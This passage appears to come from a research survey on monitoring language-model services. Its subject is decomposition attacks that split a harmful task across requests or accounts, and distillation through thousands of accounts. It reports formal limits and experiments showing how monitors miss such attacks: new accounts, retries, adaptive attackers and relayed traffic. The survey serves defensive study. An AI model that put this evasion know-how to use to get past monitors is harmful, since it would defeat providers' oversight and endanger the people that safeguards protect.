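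In the worst case, a monitor that must always be right needs 2ᴺ checks, one for each subset. Suppose every check so far has come back harmless, but the monitor has not yet checked some subset S. The results would be the same whether every subset is harmless or S alone is harmful, so the monitor must give the same verdict in both cases, and that verdict is wrong in one of them.

If the monitor remembers three items, a, b and c, there are eight subsets:

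∅, {a}, {b}, {c}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c}, {a, b, c}.

Finding seven combinations harmless does not show whether the eighth is harmful. Twenty fragments have 1,048,576 subsets, so at one check per second, checking them all for a single new request could take 12 days. The obstacle here is the checking, since recording which of the 20 fragments have appeared takes only 20 bits.

Checking subsets at random doesn't help much. Suppose there is an even chance that no subset is harmful, and otherwise exactly one is, chosen at random. If a monitor makes q checks and declares the request safe whenever it finds nothing harmful, it will be wrong with probability at least ½(1 − q/2ᴺ). To keep the error rate to at most one third, it needs at least 2ᴺ/3 checks, or about 350,000 for 20 items.

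The bound no longer holds if adding material never removes harm, because any harmful subset then makes the whole set harmful. One check of everything the monitor remembers is therefore enough to determine whether any subset is harmful, whatever the value of N.

Checking is also manageable in the intermediate case where harm always involves a harmful subset of at most three remembered items, because the monitor can ignore larger subsets.

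| Items remembered | Arbitrary harm test | Harm always involves a harmful subset of at most three items | Adding items never removes harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 checks | 8 checks | 1 check |
| 20 | 1,048,576 checks | 1,351 checks | 1 check |

For decomposition attacks, it is usually reasonable to assume that extra answers never remove harm. An attacker can ignore any answer they don't need, so someone with all three digits can still open the lock after asking for a cake recipe. The closure model makes this assumption. It is less safe when a monitor judges an AI agent's actions, because an extra step, such as encrypting a file before sending it, can make a sequence harmless.

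If the whole set is harmful, the monitor can remove items one at a time, as with minimal unsafe sets, to find which ones make it harmful. This takes at most N further checks, so 20 items need at most 21 checks in total. The monitor should also test the history without the new request. If the history is already harmful, a single check of the whole set would flag every later request, even harmless ones.

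A real harm test may not be reliable enough for this shortcut. A language model that recognises three dangerous fragments side by side might miss them among 1,000 unrelated answers. Its verdict could then change from harmful to harmless as the history grows, even though the danger remains. Checking every group of up to three items would avoid long inputs, but 1,000 items would require about 167 million checks. A provider therefore needs either a way to find the relevant parts of a long history or a test that works well on all of it.

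### Learning a dangerous combination from limited examples

A provider may also be unable to choose which combinations it tests. La Malfa and colleagues consider a monitor that must learn which combination is dangerous from labelled histories that each contain only a few fragments. Suppose there are 100 known fragments, the dangerous combination consists of four of them, and each history contains at most ten. There are 3,921,225 possible combinations of four, and one history can rule out at most 210.

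Even after 1,000 such histories, if the monitor must have at least a 99% chance of flagging the dangerous combination, whichever one it is, it will unnecessarily flag at least 88% of the possible combinations on average. La Malfa and colleagues' more encouraging result about learning from examples avoids this limit because it requires only a low average error rate.

This limit also no longer applies if the provider can test larger sets. It can leave out one fragment at a time and test the other 99. If those 99 are harmless together, the omitted fragment is part of the dangerous combination, so 100 tests identify all four of its fragments. A provider that commissions its own tests could do this, but one that learns only from past incidents could not.

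### Separating helpfulness from harmlessness

Providers often use one model to write an answer and another to decide whether to release it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives conditions under which this arrangement is sound. It represents an AI system as an "AIOracle", which learns from data and then responds to prompts. A predicate φ is true if a response is acceptable, given the prompt and its context.

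The paper defines completeness as the probability p that a response satisfies φ when nobody is attacking the system. Security means that an attacker with specified powers, such as seeing the model or altering its training data, can raise the failure rate above 1 − p by at most a small amount ε. The definition excludes attacks that succeed trivially, such as training a model entirely on false statements and then asking about them.

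Suppose that an acceptable response must be both helpful and harmless. A "creative" component, designed for helpfulness, proposes a response. A "boring" component judges whether it is harmless, and the system returns nothing if the judge rejects it. If the components have completeness p₁ and p₂, the paper's bound for the whole system is

p ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1.

Two components that are each right 99% of the time would give a system that is right at least 98% of the time. If the components are right 70% and 60% of the time, the guarantee falls to 30%. The combined system is also secure if both components are secure against the same kinds of attack and rarely fail when not under attack.

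However, the proof overlooks the case where the creative component always writes helpful but harmful responses and the boring component correctly rejects them all. Both components perform perfectly, but the user always receives an empty response, which is not helpful. The bound therefore also requires that either the creative component's responses are usually harmless or an empty response counts as acceptable. The guarantee of harmlessness doesn't need this condition, since a harmful response reaches the user only if the boring component wrongly accepts it.

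The theorem also assumes that a reliable judge exists, without showing how to build one. The paper acknowledges that no algorithm can compute φ, and it cites Ball and colleagues to explain why the judge may have to be about as complex as the component it checks.

The main limitation for decomposition is that φ applies to one response at a time. The theorem combines two requirements on the same response, so it does not contradict Spera's proof that separately safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe together. Whether the judge can stop an attack depends on the context. If the context contains the two digits a user already has, the judge can reject a request for the third, but if the user obtained those digits through other accounts, the judge will receive a request for a single digit and approve it.

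## What a provider can infer when requests come from separate identities

When a provider cannot tell which answers reach the same person, stopping an attack can require refusing innocent requests. Sun and colleagues prove how many of these a monitor must refuse to achieve a given level of protection. Other researchers have built monitors that search for related requests across accounts, with some success. The results are compatible because they depend on different assumptions about what ordinary users ask for.

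### Linkable groups and access coalitions

Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways of grouping requests. A linkable group is a set of requests that a service can connect through account details, timing, network routing and similar data. An access coalition is one person, or several people working together, who can pool all the answers they receive. Three friends who use separate accounts and share the lock's digits are one access coalition, but their requests form three linkable groups. If all the pupils at a school use one account, their requests form a single linkable group that includes many coalitions.

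The model assumes an ideal defender that lacks only the knowledge of who pools answers. This defender knows which fragment each request would supply, however the user words it, and has the complete history, correct labels for the linkable groups and unlimited computing power. Any limit on the ideal defender therefore applies to every real monitor that works from the same information.

### Why the request log cannot reveal pooling

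In the lock example, requests for the three digits from separate accounts look the same whether a burglar controls all the accounts or they belong to strangers. The monitor must therefore act the same way in both cases. Its first decision depends only on the first request and perhaps a random number, which are the same in both. Each later decision also depends on the requests and decisions before it, which are the same too. If the monitor releases all three digits, the lock opens only if a burglar controls the accounts, and the log does not show whether it opened.

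Sun and colleagues extend the argument to anything the service computes from the log, including draft answers, classifier scores, summaries, the model's internal activity and new weights from further training. Each of these is a function of the log plus randomness independent of pooling, so it has the same distribution whether or not the answers are pooled. The provider can use an output filter to make an answer less useful, but not to learn where the answer will go. That requires information from outside the log, such as a verified identity or a trusted record of what someone did with the answer.

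The argument shows that both worlds are possible, but not that they are equally likely. If hardly anyone except burglars asked for single digits, three such requests in an hour would be strong evidence of an attack. Sun and colleagues accept that timing, wording and repeated accounts can give statistical hints of an attack, so their numerical limits need a stronger assumption.

### The price of protection when each request gets one attempt

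The stronger assumption is role exchangeability. For each fragment, the attacker makes exactly one request, and the rest are matched controls, which are ordinary users' requests for the same functionality. Each of these requests is equally likely to be the attacker's, given everything the monitor can see. No fragment belongs to two tasks.

Suppose that, besides the attacker, four ordinary users want the lock's first digit, ten want the second and twenty want the third. A monitor that blocks the attacker's request for the first digit half the time must also block two of the four ordinary requests on average, because it cannot tell them apart. In general, if a fragment has c matched controls (ordinary requests that look the same as the attacker's), blocking the attacker there with probability P also blocks cP ordinary requests on average. The monitor blocks the fewest ordinary requests by targeting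 the fragment with the smallest c. If that value is d, disrupting the task with probability r blocks at least dr ordinary requests on average.

With several tasks, these costs add up. Let D be the sum of the smallest numbers over all tasks, and let B be the number of ordinary requests the monitor may block on average. To keep the success rate of every task at or below q, the monitor must disrupt each one with probability at least 1 − q, which costs at least D(1 − q). The lowest achievable success rate for the worst-protected task is therefore

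attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D).

A monitor can reach this limit by making one random choice at the start. With probability B/D, it blocks one fragment of every task for everyone, choosing the fragment whose blocking affects the fewest requests. Otherwise it blocks nothing. For the lock, D is 4, so a budget of one blocked request leaves the attacker a 75% chance of success.

Sun and colleagues' dataset contains 91 tasks with 365 fragments in total. If each fragment has one matched control, D is 91, so stopping every attack would mean blocking 91 of the 365 controls, or 24.9%. Under a 1% cap, the monitor can block only 3.65 controls, and attack success is 1 − 3.65/91, or about 96%. With the 11,393 controls that the researchers actually collected, D is 1,998. Stopping every attack would then mean blocking 17.5% of the controls, and attack success under the 1% cap would be about 94%.

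Using one coin for all the tasks matters if the attacker needs only one task to succeed. With 91 separate coins, each task would still succeed 96% of the time, but at least one would almost certainly succeed. A provider that wants to protect as many tasks as possible on average can instead start with those that require blocking the fewest controls. Blocking 2.23% of the controls then protects a quarter of the tasks. Protection also requires blocking fewer controls if tasks share fragments, because one refusal can disrupt several tasks. When Sun and colleagues merged 80% of the fragments across tasks, the share of controls blocked for full protection fell from 17.5% to 13.4%.

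### Why recognisable groups of ordinary users help

The limit changes if the monitor can recognise its ordinary users. Suppose a locksmith's firm has requested first digits from the same account for years, while the attacker's request comes from a new account. The monitor can answer the firm and refuse the new account. Even if it also refused the firm's first request, that would be a tiny share of the firm's requests over the years.

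Sun and colleagues analyse a rule that chooses one necessary fragment per task and refuses the first request for it from any unfamiliar group. Let d be the share of matched controls that the rule blocks when it is always active. If a coin toss activates it with probability λ, then

share of controls blocked = λd, and attack success = 1 − λ.

When the ordinary requests for each fragment came from one stable group, full protection meant losing about 0.80% of the controls. When every ordinary user appeared as a new group, the loss was 17.54%. Across 800 random groupings between these extremes, the median attack success with a 1% cap was 80.24%, and the middle 90% of groupings ranged from 36.0% to 90.9%.

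Nobody outside the providers can tell where real traffic lies in this range, because public chat logs do not show which accounts belong together. A low average refusal rate can also be unfair, since new customers receive all the refusals.

### What changes when attackers can try again

After a refusal, an attacker can ask again, and so can an ordinary user. Let R be the number of attempts each person makes before giving up, and let β be the share of ordinary requests, including repeats, that the monitor blocks. Let d now be the share of ordinary users who would have to lose access for full protection. The limit becomes

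attack success = max(0, 1 − β / (d × [R − (R − 1)β])).

The table uses a 1% cap on blocked requests and d = 0.0506, which matches the median of the random groupings.

| Attempts allowed | Attack success | Ordinary users who never get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.2% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 0.50% |
| 16 | 98.75% | 0.06% |

To stop an attacker who tries 16 times, the monitor must refuse all 16 attempts, and it must do the same to ordinary users who want that fragment. Each of them then adds 16 blocked requests instead of one, so a cap on blocked requests lets the monitor turn away far fewer people, as the last column shows.

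The result depends on this way of counting. Sun and colleagues also derive a version that counts people instead of requests. If f is the share of ordinary users who never get their answer, then

attack success = max(0, 1 − f/d).

The success rate no longer depends on the number of attempts and stays at 80.2% under a 1% cap. Retries therefore make protection harder for the ideal defender only if a person refused 16 times is counted 16 times. Most providers would probably care more about how many people they turn away than about the total number of refusals.

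Real monitors also do not detect the same fragment in every wording, so their decisions can vary between attempts. If those decisions were independent, a monitor that stops 90% of attempts would let at least one of 16 through 81% of the time. The attacker also learns from each decision what the monitor allows, while the monitor gets no feedback on whether a refusal stopped an attacker or an ordinary user. In simulations, an attacker who learned only from these decisions succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who never adapted.

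### The test on 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues tested ten policies on synthetic programming tasks related to cybersecurity, run only in an isolated environment. Of 491 candidate tasks, 262 met the conditions for a decomposition attack, and 91 of those had at least ten matched controls for every fragment. Language models created the controls by rewriting the fragments for innocent settings. The researchers kept a control only if its answer passed the same automated tests as the answer to the original fragment. They also added 1.5 million unrelated requests, most of them from real chat logs.

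For each fragment, the researchers rotated which of the equivalent requests belonged to the attacker, so that no policy could succeed by recognising a particular wording. They counted a policy as usable if it blocked at most 1% of matched controls and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests. The main test used 21 of the 91 tasks, and a second test used 23 tasks from families that were new to the defences. The table shows results, in percent, with one attempt per fragment.

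| Policy | Attack success, main test | Controls blocked | Attack success, unfamiliar tasks | Controls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6 | 1.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Guard model, current request only | 100 | 0 | 99.0 | 0.3 |
| Retrieval of similar requests | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Clustering with a judge | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Running summary with a judge | 97.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 64.7 |
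| Judge with task descriptions | 94.4 | 1.4 | 48.6 | 19.0 |
| Ledger of neutral records with a judge | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Matching to known fragments | 93.9 | 1.4 | 83.5 | 4.6 |
| Exact knowledge of fragments, one global ledger | 0 | 22.3 | 0 | 25.5 |

No usable policy brought attack success below 97.6%. The last policy was given the exact fragment each request would supply, and it refused any request that would complete a task when everyone's answers were counted together. It stopped every attack but blocked more than a fifth of the controls. When it counted answers separately for each linkable group, it blocked no controls, but attackers with new accounts always succeeded. A policy given the access coalitions would have stopped every attack without refusing any ordinary users.

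The global ledger blocks more than it would need to with hindsight, because it has to decide as requests arrive. On one set of 2,167 controls, it blocked 22.35%, while the best hitting set chosen in hindsight would have blocked 17.12%. In the lock example, the ledger releases whichever two digits people request first and then withholds the third from everyone, even if that is the most popular digit. With hindsight, the provider would withhold the least popular one.

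Whether this harm to legitimate users is acceptable depends partly on how many people want the fragments. In one of the simulations, matched controls made up 0.061% of benign requests, so blocking a quarter of them would affect about 0.016% of all benign traffic. Sun and colleagues warn that this calculation understates the harm, because the people who need the functionality still lose it. A provider might still accept that harm for the most dangerous subjects.

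The results for the other policies are weaker evidence. Rotating the attacker's role guarantees that attack requests resemble matched controls, so the test applies the exchangeability assumption instead of checking it. Four of the policies were also poorly implemented, because they relied on a judge with only two billion parameters that read at most the first 400 characters of each request. In nearly all the matched controls, the actual request began after those 400 characters.

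Sun and colleagues partly addressed both problems in a separate analysis. They removed the irrelevant opening text and checked whether each policy's scores could separate the original attack requests from the matched controls. The area under the curve was between 0.49 and 0.54 for all eight policies, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Five of the eight could still separate requests for protected functionality from unrelated requests almost perfectly, so the scores often distinguished requests by content but not by purpose.

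Sun and colleagues limit their conclusions to the conditions they studied. The tasks are synthetic and come from a single field, and the researchers constructed the traffic and groupings themselves. The results therefore do not show how often real attackers pool answers or how closely their requests resemble those of other customers.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Providers face a similar problem on a much larger scale with distillation, in which a rival uses a model's answers to train another model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as the company banned them. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) asks what a provider can learn from the queries alone when it has no other way to link such accounts.

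Ordinary users can act alike, for example when a homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems. A provider that monitors for coordinated groups must therefore set its alarm threshold above the score that ordinary groups normally reach. Khilar calls this threshold the benign-coordination barrier. If the provider accepts false alarms in a fraction α of weeks, the barrier is the score that the most coordinated ordinary group exceeds in only that fraction of weeks. The provider detects a campaign only if the campaign's score exceeds the barrier.

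Suppose that a benign group behaving exactly like the campaign appears in a fraction π of weeks. Khilar proves that

probability of detection ≤ α/π.

The monitor cannot distinguish a week with the campaign from a week with the benign group, and the benign group is present in a fraction π of weeks. If the monitor raised an alarm in more than α/π of such weeks, the benign group alone would cause false alarms in more than π × α/π = α of all weeks, which exceeds the false-alarm limit α. With a 1% limit and a benign lookalike in 20% of weeks, the monitor can detect the campaign at most 5% of the time. If π is no larger than α, the bound does not limit detection, so rare lookalikes do little to protect an attacker.

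If the campaign does differ from ordinary behaviour, evidence accumulates over time. Let G be the divergence, in natural units, between the monitor's weekly scores with and without the campaign. The best possible test then needs about

ln(1/α) / G weeks

on average. With α at 1%, a divergence of 0.5 per week takes about nine weeks to detect, and one of 0.1 takes about 46. Imitating ordinary users therefore delays detection of a lasting campaign but does not prevent it unless the imitation is perfect.

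Khilar also derives a square-root law for how much a campaign can take before an ideal monitor would notice. Suppose a share p of ordinary queries would be useful to the copier, and the campaign sends n queries, of which m more than the usual pn are useful. When the excess is small, the total divergence is about m² / (2p(1 − p)n). Keeping it below ln(1/α) gives

m ≈ √(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/α)).

In Khilar's data, p was 1.48% and the simulated campaigns sent 1,640 queries a week. Over twelve weeks, these figures allow about 51 extra useful queries, on top of the 291 that the same number of ordinary queries would contain. Running the campaign four times as long only doubles the number of extra queries. But the calculation assumes that the monitor already knows which accounts to watch, so a campaign could take more from a real provider.

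These limits are less reassuring for decomposition. Copying a model takes thousands of answers, whereas the tasks in Sun and colleagues' test needed two to six. So few requests provide almost no evidence for a statistical test, and Khilar's monitor ignored accounts with fewer than ten queries a week.

Khilar tested the monitor on 17 weeks of real chat logs that were not used to design it, with simulated campaigns of 50 accounts. Three versions of the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. One version also caught disguised campaigns in 50% to 96% of weeks, while the other two missed them all. None caught the hardest campaign in more than 4% of weeks. All three usually raised a false alarm when ten accounts ran an ordinary test of the model's mathematical ability, which can closely resemble copying.

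The campaigns also made up an unusually large share of the monitored accounts, between 14% and 50%. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no version that both detected campaigns and kept false alarms at the intended level. However, campaigns that escaped every detector gave a model at most 42% of the improvement that a detectable campaign gave it, although this result comes from one small model and one mathematics benchmark.

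Real campaigns vary in how easy they are to detect. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba, through more than 3,500 accounts. That is several hundred exchanges per account per day, enough for a monitor of single accounts to notice. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a case that is harder to detect. Anthropic said that Moonshot AI had relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days. Each account sent only about six requests a day, and real people had written them. If relayed requests follow the same pattern as other users' requests, the α/π bound applies, and no monitor could separate them by their content. Khilar did not simulate a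 relay, so it is still unknown how closely the patterns match.

### Monitors that search across accounts

Several monitors have nevertheless detected divided tasks without knowing who sent the requests. Liao and colleagues treat this as a search problem. When a new request arrives, their system searches earlier requests for any that might serve the same purpose, then gives them all to a guard model together with the new one. Ordinary search tools match similar wording, so they would not connect a robot builder's questions about battery chemistry and motor torque. The researchers therefore trained a small encoder of 22 million parameters to place requests from the same task close together.

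On reworded requests, the encoder's top ten results contained 64.9% of a task's other fragments, compared with 58.8% for the best alternative, a model more than 25 times larger. A guard model based on Llama 3.1 8B recognised 49.5% of harmful cases when given one retrieved request and 76.5% when given five. With five requests, about 91% of the cases it flagged were harmful, though this share would be much lower in real traffic, where attacks are rarer.

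Liao and colleagues then hid the fragments among 50,000 real user queries. The encoder's top result still came from the right task 95.7% of the time. The figure fell to 77.2% when they added five similar-looking requests from other tasks for each fragment, so similar requests were a much bigger problem than unrelated traffic. In the hardest version, the five search models they compared were right for 88% to 96% of benign requests but only 51% to 62% of harmful ones.

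*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for suspicious clusters of requests. A lightweight monitor first scores each request, and the system groups it with similar requests from all accounts. When a cluster contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one. Most requests never reach this last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

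In the attack they tested, a weaker model divided cybersecurity exercises among agents based on GPT-5.2, none of which had the full objective. The weaker model solved none of the exercises alone and 37% to 40% with the agents' help. The researchers mixed the agents' conversations with benign ones and compared the clustering monitor with a standard monitor that judges one conversation at a time.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations refused |
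|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Clustering helped in both conditions, but both monitors caught fewer attacks when there was more benign traffic. When benign traffic outnumbered attacks 100 to 1, the clustering monitor refused about 1.5 benign conversations for every harmful conversation in the data, and attacks make up a far smaller share of traffic on real services. Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions. Brown and colleagues used the failures to improve the monitor and found that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused similar attempts across accounts. They conclude that the monitor makes distributed attacks easier to catch but does not solve the problem.

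Earlier the same year, two of the researchers behind the impossibility results had reported in *TwinGate* (2026) that a monitor outperformed three other defences by retrieving earlier requests with a similar intent from mixed, untraceable traffic. The retrieval policy in the table is an adapted version of that monitor. In the later test against matched controls, it had no usable setting that blocked anything, even after Sun and colleagues repaired a fault that had cut off most of each request.

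Whether retrieval and clustering work depends on what other users ask for. They work if requests that serve the same harmful purpose usually come from the same party. In the experiments by Brown and colleagues, the benign traffic was mainly ordinary coding and web tasks, so a cluster of suspicious requests was good evidence of an attack. The standard monitor caught more than half of the attacks by itself, which suggests that many fragments were already somewhat suspicious. Sun and colleagues assume instead that many unconnected people want exactly the same fragments. A cluster then contains requests from all of these people, and the monitor has to refuse all of the requests or none.

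Both situations probably occur in practice. Few people need an unusual step in a network intrusion, but many need help reading a file or parsing text. A provider could measure how many unconnected customers request each fragment to find out which assumption fits a given subject. Liao and colleagues note that searching everyone's history requires the provider to store sensitive conversations, and that the provider may mistake one person's unrelated questions for parts of a plot.

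### What identity checks, approval and costly accounts would add

Because a provider cannot detect pooling from the log, better protection requires information or constraints from elsewhere. If the provider verified who holds each account, a monitor could keep one ledger per person, and opening a second account would no longer reset that person's record. Anthropic's *Identity verification* describes a check that requires a physical government ID and a selfie, which an outside company, Persona, collects and holds. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users worry about how long companies will keep these data and what else they might do with them. Identity checks also do not prevent pooling within groups, since three friends who each prove their identity can still share the lock's digits.

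Researchers studied this trade-off long before language models, in work on Sybil attacks, where one party poses as many. *Clear Human Web* (2026) recounts Douceur's proof that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities. It also describes later work warning that few authorities have everyone's trust and that demands for sensitive information drive users away. The paper proposes that governments issue each person a limited number of anonymous tokens per period, which would tell websites nothing about the visitor.

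Such tokens would limit how many times someone decomposing a task could start a new session, but they would not show which sessions belong together. If a monitor allows two digits per session, two tokens are enough to open the lock. *Clear Human Web* also describes SyRA, a system that gives each person one pseudonym per service. That would suit this problem better, because a monitor could add up one person's requests without learning their name.

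Authorisation depends on what users need as well as who they are. Applicants to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a programme for security professionals, may have to describe their organisation and the defensive work they want to do, and approval is not automatic. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check and, from September 2026, a physical security key among the requirements for individuals. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards.

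In Sun and colleagues' model, approval lets the service recognise ordinary users. If three of the four people with an innocent need for the lock's first digit obtain approval and the attacker cannot, the service can answer those three and refuse everyone else. Full protection then means refusing one innocent person instead of four. However, applicants must disclose more about themselves, and the scheme fails if an approved user turns out to be the attacker.

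A provider can also make accounts expensive to keep. *Beyond Identity Creation* (2026) analyses systems in which every account must complete fresh computational work in each period. Under its conditions, keeping s accounts active for T periods costs at least

sT/A,

where the unit is one honest user's cost for one period and A is the speed advantage of the attacker's best hardware. In its measurements, one processor core could sustain one account per period, compared with about 80,000 when each account only had to send a signed message.

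Such costs would burden large-scale copying far more than decomposition. With A = 3, keeping 5,380 accounts active for ten daily periods would cost at least as much as about 17,900 days of honest use. Keeping three accounts active for one day, which is enough to collect the three digits of the lock, could cost as little as one day of honest use.
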